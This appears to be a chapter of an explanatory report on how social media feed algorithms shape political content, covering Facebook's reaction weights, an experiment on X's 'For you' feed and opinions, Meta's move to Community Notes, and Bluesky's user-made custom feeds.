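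Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that changing people's feeds in Meta's 2020 election experiments had no substantive effect on polarisation. Those findings make it harder to blame the feed for users' opinions, but a party can still campaign more harshly without making anyone more partisan.

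### The weights Facebook cut

In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like because it thought they showed a stronger response. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weight of "angry" that year, but Facebook dropped the proposal at the last minute because it didn't want to distinguish between emotions, though weighting them all equally was no more neutral.

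The table shows how later cuts would have affected the post in the example, if its long comments had stayed at 30 points each.

| Period | Weight of an angry reaction | Score of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 5 | 125 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 120 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 107.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 100 |

The last cut only lowers the post's score to that of the post with 100 likes, because most of its points come from comments, and angry comments could still add points. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments and made each "love" or "sad" reaction worth two likes. Staff had asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for "angry" would be easier to defend in public.

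After the cut to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook had therefore tolerated the harm for longer than its business required. It could have learned this sooner by testing the cut in 2019.

Another weight, which was harder to remove, raised a post in someone's feed if the software expected people further along a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it, even if the person seeing it was unlikely to do either. In the spring of 2020, Facebook stopped using this weight for posts about civic issues and health, after tests showed that this reduced false content. But staff warned in an internal proposal that the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of unrest, so they wanted to stop using the weight for all posts there.

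Zuckerberg resisted applying the change more broadly. Anna Stepanov, who led the team that proposed it, reported his position after a meeting in April 2020: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was a measure Facebook had created to serve people's relationships. Zuckerberg was now protecting it from a change meant to make those interactions less harmful.

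Demotions could also fail for a technical reason. Merrill and Oremus report that an average post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion because the formula had no upper limit. Facebook often demoted a bad post by halving its score, which would leave a post with a billion points at 500 million, easily enough to stay at the top of a feed.

### How quickly the company learned

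Facebook did much of what one would want from anyone with this much power. A spokeswoman told Metz that it had run three tests of the new measure before launch. Its staff then looked for harm, recorded what they found and proposed remedies, some of which the company adopted within months. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, argued that people will exploit any ranking system, so the company employs a team to find and limit the damage.

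But Facebook moved faster when its growth was at risk. In April 2018, it found that the new measure was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had chosen 11 countries where the feed would rely less on the measure and show more video. After the researchers' report on European parties came out in April 2019, Facebook took about a year to stop using the reshare prediction for civic posts and 17 months to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero.

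People outside the company could do little to speed this up. Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that it weighted reactions only "a little more than likes", when it actually weighted them five times as much. Parties and publishers that suspected the feed rewarded anger had no published weights to check. The public learned the weights in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to regulators and Congress.

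### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook tried to measure a shared value more directly by asking users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that users were more likely to call a post bad if many people had seen it. Facebook trained a model to predict these judgements and demoted posts predicted to be bad for the world.

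The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. Staff wrote in a summary that the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". They then tried a second version, which demoted more posts but less strongly. It left more objectionable material in the feed but didn't reduce how often people opened the app or how long they stayed, and the company approved it. Bernstein and colleagues describe the effort as cancelled, which is true only of the first version.

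The fall in use doesn't prove that the stronger version made users worse off. They may have opened the app less because they saw fewer posts they enjoyed, or because fewer arguments drew them back. The survey answers also have limits, since a majority may call a post bad for the world for defending an unpopular minority. Still, Facebook had asked people about the common good and then rejected the version that gave their answers more weight. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the company never decided on a change solely because of its effect on time spent.

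Facebook also accepted a calmer feed in an emergency. After the American election in November 2020, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's secret scores for the quality of news publishers. CNN and National Public Radio became more visible, and highly partisan pages on the right and left became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but executives said they had always meant it to be temporary.

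There were obstacles besides commercial goals. Two people told Roose and colleagues that Facebook had restricted a tool for demoting posts that attracted hateful comments because it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, denied this and said the tool could have punished publishers for their followers' behaviour. His objection has some force, since opponents could get a publisher's posts demoted by flooding them with hateful comments.

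### From less politics to more

In February 2021, Facebook began testing a feed with less news and political content. Its user surveys supported the change, and later that year it put less weight on whether people were likely to comment on or share a political post. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, studied 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations. Average reactions to a news post fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to posts from 21 sports, shopping and entertainment pages rose. The news organisations hadn't cut back on posting, so the ranking is the most likely cause, though reactions only approximate what people saw.

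Facebook's owner, Meta, reversed some of its content policies on 7 January 2025, and Axios' *Meta eliminating fact-checking to combat "censorship"* (2025) lists the main changes. Zuckerberg ended the company's work with American fact-checkers in favour of Community Notes, which users write and rate. He brought back political content and lifted some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Automatic filters would look only for illegal material and other serious violations.

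Zuckerberg said he was replacing the old system because it had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship. Mill's case against silencing opinions gives this some support, since fact-checkers can be wrong too. Under the old system, Meta demoted posts that fact-checkers rated false. The new notes carry "no penalties", according to a post by Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, quoted in Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*. A false post could therefore carry a correction and still spread as widely as its ranking score allowed.

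Critics saw a political motive. James Steyer, head of the children's media group Common Sense Media (2025), accused Zuckerberg of protecting Meta's profits and seeking favour with political leaders. The timing supports the suspicion, since Donald Trump was about to return to office and Meta had just put one of his allies on its board. Zuckerberg himself cited the political climate after the election, as Sanders and Catalanello (2025) report in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*. The ruling in *Moody* doesn't stop a company from changing its feed to please a government.

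Talaga and colleagues found that the average number of reactions to a news post then rose from about 633 to 1,193. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. The data end on 13 February 2025, so excitement around Trump's first weeks back in office may explain part of the rise. Their best estimate also puts the start of the rise in early December, before Meta's announcement, though the margin of error extends to 12 January.

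In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. According to Geekweek's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą*, ordinary users there can't see the notes yet and fact-checkers are still working, but Meta says it will consider phasing them out if the test succeeds. Meta says that 1.4 million Americans take part and that users now produce more notes than fact-checkers produced fact-checks. Those figures measure activity, as did the points Facebook's feed gave for comments in 2018. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

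Meta's Oversight Board wants the company to keep fact-checkers as well as the notes, as Geo News reports in *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Its co-chair, Paolo Carozza, said the two could coexist. The board's policy advice doesn't bind Meta, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so other investors can't overrule him. Users in the 16 countries can apply to write notes, but they have no vote on whether the fact-checkers stay.

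## X: an experiment on what its feed does to political opinions

Most of what the public knows about Facebook's 2018 change comes from leaked documents. Outsiders could test X's feed without the company's help, because in 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought the company, users could choose between two feeds. The default, "For you", used an algorithm to rank posts and add some from accounts the user didn't follow. "Following" showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 Americans to spend seven weeks on one feed or the other, then compared their political opinions.

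### How the experiment worked

The survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel. In July 2023, 6,043 people who used X at least several times a month completed a first survey, which asked about their party and their feelings towards Democrats and Republicans. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them a feed. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and returning for a second survey in late August or September, which 4,965 completed.

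Of those 4,965 people, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 the chronological one. Within each group, people were randomly assigned to switch feeds or stay. Among those who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 had to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 580 had to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. Gauthier and colleagues compared those who switched with those who stayed within each group, so the study was two experiments in one.

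In the second survey, 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Paid participants may exaggerate, so the researchers also offered a browser extension that recorded which feed a participant was using. Among those who used it, 89 per cent were on their assigned feed, though people willing to install it may be unusually cooperative. The results below compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they kept to it, which probably makes the effects look slightly smaller than they were.

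The extension also saved the first 100 posts that each person would see on either feed. A language model, Llama 3, labelled the posts as liberal, conservative or neither, and sorted the accounts behind them into types such as news organisations and political activists. The researchers checked samples of the labels against human judgements. Separately, they listed the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who agreed to this.

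### What changed

The table gives the average result in each of the four groups after seven weeks. The first row is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a participant's priorities matched issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are percentages of participants. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Difference (95% interval) | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
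|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | 9.8 | 10.0 |

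Switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching away from it made no statistically significant difference to any of these outcomes. Only 580 people switched to it, so the intervals for that group are wide. A difference of 5.5 percentage points amounts to about 32 people who came to see the Trump investigations as unacceptable, but the true number could be anywhere from 5 to 59.

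Testing many opinions also raises the chance that one will appear to change through luck, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.04 to 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would take someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 per cent of it. An index of engagement with X rose by a similar amount, 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25).

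The researchers found no effect on whether people called themselves Democrats or Republicans, or on partisan animosity (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party). Their estimate for the two together was almost exactly zero. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one of the researchers' universities, describes the shift as "pro-Republican", but the shift was in views on particular issues. Party identity may take longer than seven weeks to change.

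Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change, and Democrats' views hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues regard this as a strong indication that the groups differed, but their sample was too small to compare them reliably.

### What the algorithm put in front of people

The algorithmic feed favoured popular posts. Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The two feeds also contained different mixes of posts, broken down by percentage below.

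| Posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| With conservative content | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| With liberal content | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| From news organisations | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, partly because 46 per cent of participants were Democrats and 21 per cent were Republicans. In every hundred posts, the algorithmic feed showed two or three more conservative ones than the chronological feed. It also showed about 15 fewer from news organisations, a much larger change, along with six more from activists and nine more from entertainment accounts. A participant who switched to the algorithmic feed might therefore have learned about the Trump investigations less from reporters and more from people campaigning about them.

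Who changed their minds depended on how people responded to the feed as well as on what was in it. The conservative share of the political posts people saw rose more for Democrats (from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent). The algorithm also gave liberal activists about as many extra places in the feed as conservative ones, but participants who switched to it followed more conservative activists and no more liberal ones.

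### Why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect

Suppose a woman follows 20 accounts that each post once a day. The algorithmic feed also includes posts by activists she has never heard of, and she follows two of them. When she goes back to the chronological feed, those two write 2 of its 22 daily posts, about 9 per cent, although the algorithm is now off.

Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this in the accounts people followed. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and switched to the algorithmic one, the share of conservative activists in the accounts they followed rose by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). The researchers then used the extension to see what these participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in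 the feeds of people who had never switched. The interval is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points) because few participants ran the extension. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

People who were already on the algorithmic feed had probably chosen many of their accounts under its influence. After switching to the chronological feed, they kept following similar kinds of accounts, and their opinions barely changed. Their combined index moved 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal as large as the original 0.12 shift is very unlikely.

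However, Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the algorithm's effect persists by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the researchers accept that they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. The opinions might also have lasted even without the followed accounts, since people don't usually change their minds back without a reason. A more direct test would move the same people on to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and then off it for another seven.

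### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The result seems to conflict with a large study of the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

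Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed. Leaving it had no detectable effect on political attitudes in their study or in the X experiment. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that users in the 2020 study had already followed accounts that the algorithm had promoted, and that those accounts went on influencing them. If so, finding no change after the algorithm was turned off would be little evidence of what it had done earlier.

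They find some support in experiments that paid people to stop using Facebook altogether, which also meant they no longer saw posts there from accounts they followed. One experiment reduced political polarisation in 2018. Another seemed to reduce support for Trump in 2020, though the result missed the researchers' preset threshold. This support is weak because people who leave Facebook also gain free time and lose everything else on the service.

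Facebook's algorithm in 2020 may simply never have had the effect that X's had in 2023. Facebook also temporarily gave more weight to the quality of news publishers after the election, so participants who left the algorithmic feed may not have been leaving its usual version. To find out, researchers would have to switch Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it, but there are few such people because the algorithmic feed is the default.

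### How far the result reaches

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collects comments from four academics who weren't involved in the experiment. All four consider it rigorous, but they disagree with some broader conclusions people might draw from it. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor at the University of Navarra, warns against assuming that every network has the same influence, and points out that a seven-week experiment can't show the effect of years of use. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán adds that the participants already used X often, so the results don't show how the algorithm would affect a newcomer.

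In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, written for Bocconi University, Costa asks what might happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. One hint is that, after seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed held views very similar to those of people who had been using it all along. For example, 40.9 per cent of the new users had an unfavourable view of Zelensky, compared with 41.0 per cent of the established ones. This would make sense if most of the effect came early and then levelled off, but it could also be a coincidence, since different kinds of people had chosen the two feeds.

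The timing of the experiment may matter too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates replacing a platform's ranking with a chronological feed. The switch cut engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but raised it in about a third of the months. The simulation didn't cover opinions, but if the effect on engagement can change direction from month to month, an experiment run in one summer is weak evidence about the effect on political opinions in other years.

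Multiplying 5.5 percentage points by the number of X users would not give the total effect, because most of them were already on the algorithmic feed. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, thinks the influence could still extend beyond the fifth or so of American adults who use X, because journalists and politicians are very active there and carry arguments from X into newspapers and parliaments.

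### Effect and intent

The experiment measured what the feed did, not what anyone at X wanted it to do. A ranking can favour one side without any political instruction. Under the weights X published in August 2026, a like is worth 0.5 and a reply 5. A news report with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An activist's post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. If conservative activists provoked more replies than other people, their posts would rise in the feed.

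Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the political shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention, and that the same method could favour other political views elsewhere. The platform's history gives this explanation some support. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk owned the company. They ran their own experiment about a year before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024.

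There is separate evidence that Musk has directed changes to the ranking. In February 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that he was angry because President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had attracted more views than his own. According to the report, engineers working overnight multiplied the ranking scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk called the report bogus. The code that Twitter released that spring contained labels for posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, takes this code as proof that the ranking favored Musk's posts. The company's engineers said they used the labels only to monitor results.

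Musk himself also announced in January 2025 that X would promote more informative and entertaining posts. He said too much negativity was making people spend time on the app that they later regretted. Facebook's reasoning in 2018 was similar, and in both cases one man chose the value. In October 2026, Musk announced two further changes. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

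None of these was an order to promote conservative opinions, and nobody has shown that any of them caused the tilt in the experiment. Wiedemann argues that Musk no longer needs to give such an order, because X's model has learned that anger holds people's attention and that right-wing populists are good at provoking it. He offers no measurements of the current feed to support this. But intent matters less once an owner knows about a tilt, because leaving it in place is then also a choice.

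### What X has published since 2023

X has replaced the ranking system that Gauthier and colleagues tested. CSMaP called the code released in 2023 highly redacted and incomplete. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new code within a week and update it every four weeks. The code appeared on 20 January. The new system used a model based on Grok to predict users' reactions, but the release left out the model's weights. X's notes of 15 May describe an update that added a small trained version of the model, which outsiders could run. The notes list no updates between these two releases.

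In July, Musk went further and promised to publish all of X's code after a security review. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that he also promised to invite outside reviewers to check whether the live system matched it. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included the weights. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system themselves. This is good evidence that the published code works, but it doesn't establish that X runs the same code and trained model for its users.

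X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where people can look up labels that may limit the reach of their accounts or posts. Kumari reports that the pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. Users could learn from the page that X had demoted one of their posts, but not whether the feed as a whole favoured one party. Finding that out requires data on many people's feeds, like the data Gauthier and colleagues collected with their extension.

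The 2023 algorithm may still influence what the 2026 system shows, because the newer system relies on the accounts a user follows and the posts they have engaged with. Someone who followed an activist because of the 2023 algorithm would therefore be more likely to see that activist's posts today.

### One owner and a late off switch

Users can't dismiss Musk, and he can change the ranking far faster than outsiders can study it. The experiment ended in September 2023, and *Nature* published the results in February 2026, four weeks after X released the code for a different system. If the tilt was a mistake, the research came too late to correct it in the feed that caused it. X could run a similar test much faster by surveying random groups of its own users, but an owner who likes the result has little reason to look for a problem or disclose one.

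Newspaper owners have long promoted their politics too, but anyone can buy a newspaper and see its front page, whereas each X user sees a different feed and can't easily tell what others are getting. A slant in the feed would be easier to see if independent researchers tested it regularly, with access that X couldn't withdraw when it disliked their findings. Musk could still choose how the feed ranks posts, and users and advertisers would be better informed when deciding whether to stay.

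Turning off the ranking doesn't remove the accounts a user followed while it was on. The user did choose to follow the activists and may be glad to have found them, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone regretted it. But as with other adaptive preferences, a person's satisfaction with their following feed is weaker evidence of a free choice if the algorithm helped select what is in it.

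Platforms could ask new users to choose a feed before the algorithm has shown them anything. They could also show existing users which of the accounts they follow first reached them through a recommendation, and let them unfollow all of those at once. If a law only required platforms to let users turn the algorithm off, users would still be following those accounts after they did so.

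## Bluesky: users choose among feeds made by others

X offered its users only two feeds, both its own. In 2020, a group at Stanford University proposed giving people a much wider choice by having independent middleware companies compete to rank their feeds. The social network Bluesky now offers a version of this, though most of the people who make its feeds are unpaid.

### The middleware proposal

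According to the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, Stanford's Program on Democracy and the Internet set up the group in January 2020 to study the power of companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter. Its leader, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, told ProMarket (2020) that these companies could sway so many people that they threatened democracy, even if their current owners behaved well. Some people approved when Twitter, then run by Jack Dorsey, flagged Donald Trump's claims about a stolen election. But Fukuyama pointed out, less than two years before Elon Musk bought Twitter, that a conservative media company might buy it and start flagging posts "in the opposite direction".

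In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, Fukuyama (2021) rejected four other remedies as inadequate: breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users move their data, and restricting how companies use it. He had told ProMarket that splitting Facebook and Google into a dozen companies would solve the problem but was too difficult politically and legally. By July 2021 he doubted that even a break-up would work, because people tend to gather on the largest network.

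Under the proposal, a platform would let other companies' software fetch its posts through its application programming interface (API). A middleware company would then rank, filter or label the posts for users who had chosen it. In the strongest version, the platform would only supply posts, and the middleware company would design everything the user saw. In the mildest version, the middleware company would add labels to the platform's own feed. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) gives the example of NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources.

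Fukuyama didn't expect the market to produce such services on its own, because platforms would resist the stronger versions and too few users would pay. He therefore wanted a law that made platforms open their APIs and share advertising revenue, and a new agency to work out the details. The plan would give the government some power over the companies that rank feeds. He told ProMarket that his group would have abandoned it if Trump had won the 2020 election, because the agency might have done whatever the president wanted. The same objection applies now that Trump is back in office.

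### How Bluesky's feeds work

Bluesky, a microblogging service similar to X, opened its feeds to outsiders without a law forcing it to. It introduced "custom feeds" in 2023. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Bluesky now has more than 45 million users and more than 100,000 custom feeds.

Bluesky runs on a set of public technical rules called the AT Protocol. The protocol's tutorial, *Write a Custom Feed*, shows how to make a feed about goblins, wizards and chaos. The feed maker's server receives a live stream of public posts from the whole network and saves the addresses of those that contain the chosen words. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the server, which returns up to 100 addresses, newest first. Bluesky then adds the text, the authors' names and the number of likes, and displays the posts.

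This feed has no ranking weights because it only checks whether a post contains one of the words. Feed makers can also write a formula like X's and give replies no weight, or accept posts only from a list of accounts they trust. The server can identify the requesting account, so a feed can be different for each user.

Separate labelling services mark posts and accounts. In its announcement of the system, Bluesky gives "satire" and "rude" as possible labels. Users who subscribe to a service choose whether the app hides posts with a given label, puts a warning on them or ignores the label. Molly White, a technology writer, runs a service that marks cryptocurrency spam, and others mark AI-generated images or posts that might trigger a phobia. When users report a post, they can choose which of their services receives the report.

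### What the company still decides

Bluesky builds its own moderation into its app, and users can add other moderation services but can't remove Bluesky's. Someone who objects can read the same network through another company's app. Switching apps doesn't get around every decision, because Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* also lists network takedowns, which remove posts from the data that apps receive. According to *AT Moderation Architecture*, Bluesky wants to separate the power to moderate from the ownership of servers, but accepts that whoever runs the servers must obey local law. Anyone may run a server, but in 2024 Bluesky's own servers still held 98.9 per cent of users' data.

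The company also decides how easily people can find custom feeds. It runs its own recommended feed, Discover, and doesn't feature custom feeds prominently when people join. One feed maker complained to Zhou and colleagues that new users saw the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States.

Discover has had better information too, since Bluesky could see clicks and views that feed makers couldn't. The company has recently started sharing detailed data on how people use the feeds. One maker welcomed this as a chance to do "real recommendation work", but the developer of a popular feed-building tool disliked the idea of more organisations learning what users do.

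Few people who make feeds write their own software, so the developers of feed-building tools also have a lot of influence. One tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85 per cent of all custom feeds in 2024. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that without rules such as compulsory access to APIs, a few companies could dominate middleware as well.

### Who makes the feeds

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed makers and two developers of feed-building tools, most of whom they recruited through Bluesky. In January 2026 they also collected data on the network's public feeds. They were able to analyse 88,302 feeds by 41,955 makers, along with up to 500 recent posts from each.

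Some interviewees had started by making feeds for themselves, because it was hard to find posts on their interests when Bluesky was new. Others wanted to rebuild communities that had existed on Twitter or older forums. The researchers distinguish between makers who mainly deliver useful posts and those who look after a community. The second group might welcome newcomers, remove spam and talk to people whose posts break the rules. One maker compared the job to a librarian's.

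Twenty of the 24 interviewees were community builders, but they were probably unusual among feed makers. In 67.5 per cent of all the feeds, none of the recent posts came from the maker. Where makers did post, a typical post in the feed received about 12 likes, reposts and replies, compared with fewer than two in the other feeds. Makers may have attracted readers by posting, or they may have kept posting because readers were already responding.

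Running a feed takes time and sometimes money. One maker had sent thousands of messages to persuade fans of a game to use Bluesky and its feeds, and admitted that this wasn't sustainable. Many feeds cost their makers nothing to run because the basic tools are free, but the developers of those tools still pay for servers. One developer had about 150 donors and a single $1,000 grant from Bluesky, which no longer covered the costs. Advertising was most successful on a large news feed, where it earned the maker an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year. About 2 per cent of the feed's posts were advertisements, and the maker gave away roughly half the money.

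Makers neglect feeds for several reasons. Some see no need to maintain them, since a keyword feed keeps working after its maker loses interest. Others don't fully understand the search rules they wrote and are afraid to change them. Readers can't message a maker through the feed, so complaints are rare. The available statistics might show that fewer people are opening a feed, but not why. One maker found it exciting to start a feed but hard to keep it going when it didn't seem to be growing.

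### How many people use them

Bluesky doesn't publish who has pinned or viewed a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had "liked" each one. The table covers all 88,302 feeds. The middle three rows are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Likes for the feed | Number of feeds | Share of all feeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | 44.4 |
| 1 to 10 | 37,800 | 42.8 |
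| 11 to 100 | 9,900 | 11.2 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.4 |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.1 |

The feeds had 1,319,921 likes in total, so at most about 4 per cent of the 31.8 million active accounts in the data had liked one. The true share must be lower, because some people liked several. But people can use a feed without liking it, so this doesn't show how many use one.

The most popular feed had 50,757 likes, nearly 4 per cent of the total. The 121 feeds with more than 1,000 likes must together have had at least 13 per cent of the total, and probably far more. 78.8 per cent of feeds had no active readers, which the researchers defined as people who had liked the feed and also liked or replied to one of its recent posts.

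In September 2026, a personalised feed called "For You" became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. Given a choice of feeds, many users had apparently picked one much like those on larger platforms. They may prefer personalised feeds, or they may have come to expect one after years on other platforms. The number of likes doesn't show which explanation is right.

### A simulation of switching providers

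People may be reluctant to leave a recommender system that has learned their tastes if the next one has to start from nothing. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens to users under different rules about their data. Earlier simulations by members of the team compared having only a general provider with having a choice between it and a specialist. The choice helped people with unusual tastes and the creators who served them, and left everyone else only slightly worse off.

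The new simulation used data on films, books and video games, and the specialist provider focused on one genre in each. Every simulated user began with the general provider and received five recommendations a day for 30 days. After the first six days, users could switch if their recommendations matched their tastes poorly and the other provider seemed better. The researchers tested three ranking algorithms and four rules about what happened to a user's history.

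In 35 of the 36 combinations, people who liked the specialist's genre got better recommendations than the general provider alone would have given them. Everyone else got worse recommendations in 29 of the combinations, though usually only slightly worse. The table shows the most extreme case, in which the data came from video games, the specialist offered platform games, and the algorithm recommended games similar to those a user had already clicked on. The figures are percentage changes in how well recommendations matched users' tastes.

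| What happens to a user's history when they switch | Platform-game fans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider keeps its own | +192.2 | −3.4 |
| The old provider deletes it and the new one starts from nothing | +192.2 | −17.5 |
| It moves with the user | +28.2 | −26.4 |
| Both providers share it | +22.2 | −12.5 |

Fans of platform games gained least when the specialist could see users' histories from the general provider. Buhayh and colleagues think this happened because other users tried the specialist too, and their histories made it harder for the algorithm to learn what the fans liked. They conclude that a choice of algorithms could be worthwhile even if platforms refuse to share data, though they still support letting people move their data, for reasons other than accuracy.

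Even the rule that worked best in this case caused more total loss than gain. In the first row, the 321 fans each gained about 0.199 on the study's scale, or 64 in total, while the other 15,839 users each lost about 0.006, or 95 in total. One could still prefer the first rule because the fans started with much worse recommendations, averaging 0.104 compared with 0.174 for everyone else.

The simulation is better evidence about entertainment than about civil peace or other shared values, because it measured only whether recommendations matched users' favourite genres. By that measure, a feed full of insults would succeed if its users liked insults. The simulation also assumed that users could tell which provider suited them.

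### Keller's objections

Daphne Keller (2021), a former Google lawyer who worked with Fukuyama at Stanford, supports middleware but identified four obstacles in *The Future of Platform Power*. She wondered whether small companies could process a large platform's data quickly enough to compete with it. Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, admitted that his group didn't know. On Bluesky, a small program is enough to run a simple feed, though one maker had to build software that could serve a million people at once during major events. Facebook has far more posts and users, so Bluesky's success doesn't prove that middleware would work there.

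Keller also warned that middleware wouldn't grow large without a way to make money. Bluesky's feeds mostly rely on hobbyists, which is consistent with her warning. Volunteers can run a gardening feed, but they are less likely to pay for a team to check political claims in dozens of languages. Fukuyama wanted a law making platforms share their advertising revenue, which could pay for such teams, but no such law exists.

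Keller objected that moderation is expensive. Facebook employs tens of thousands of moderators, and a small provider can't afford to find out what every foreign slogan or song lyric means. She suggested that providers might share a database of such facts and make their own judgements about what to show. But if the facts came from a large platform, providers might adopt its opinions along with them. She cited a rating scheme for websites in the early 2000s that relied on independent organisations to assess content. The organisations never did, partly because the work was hard and nobody paid them.

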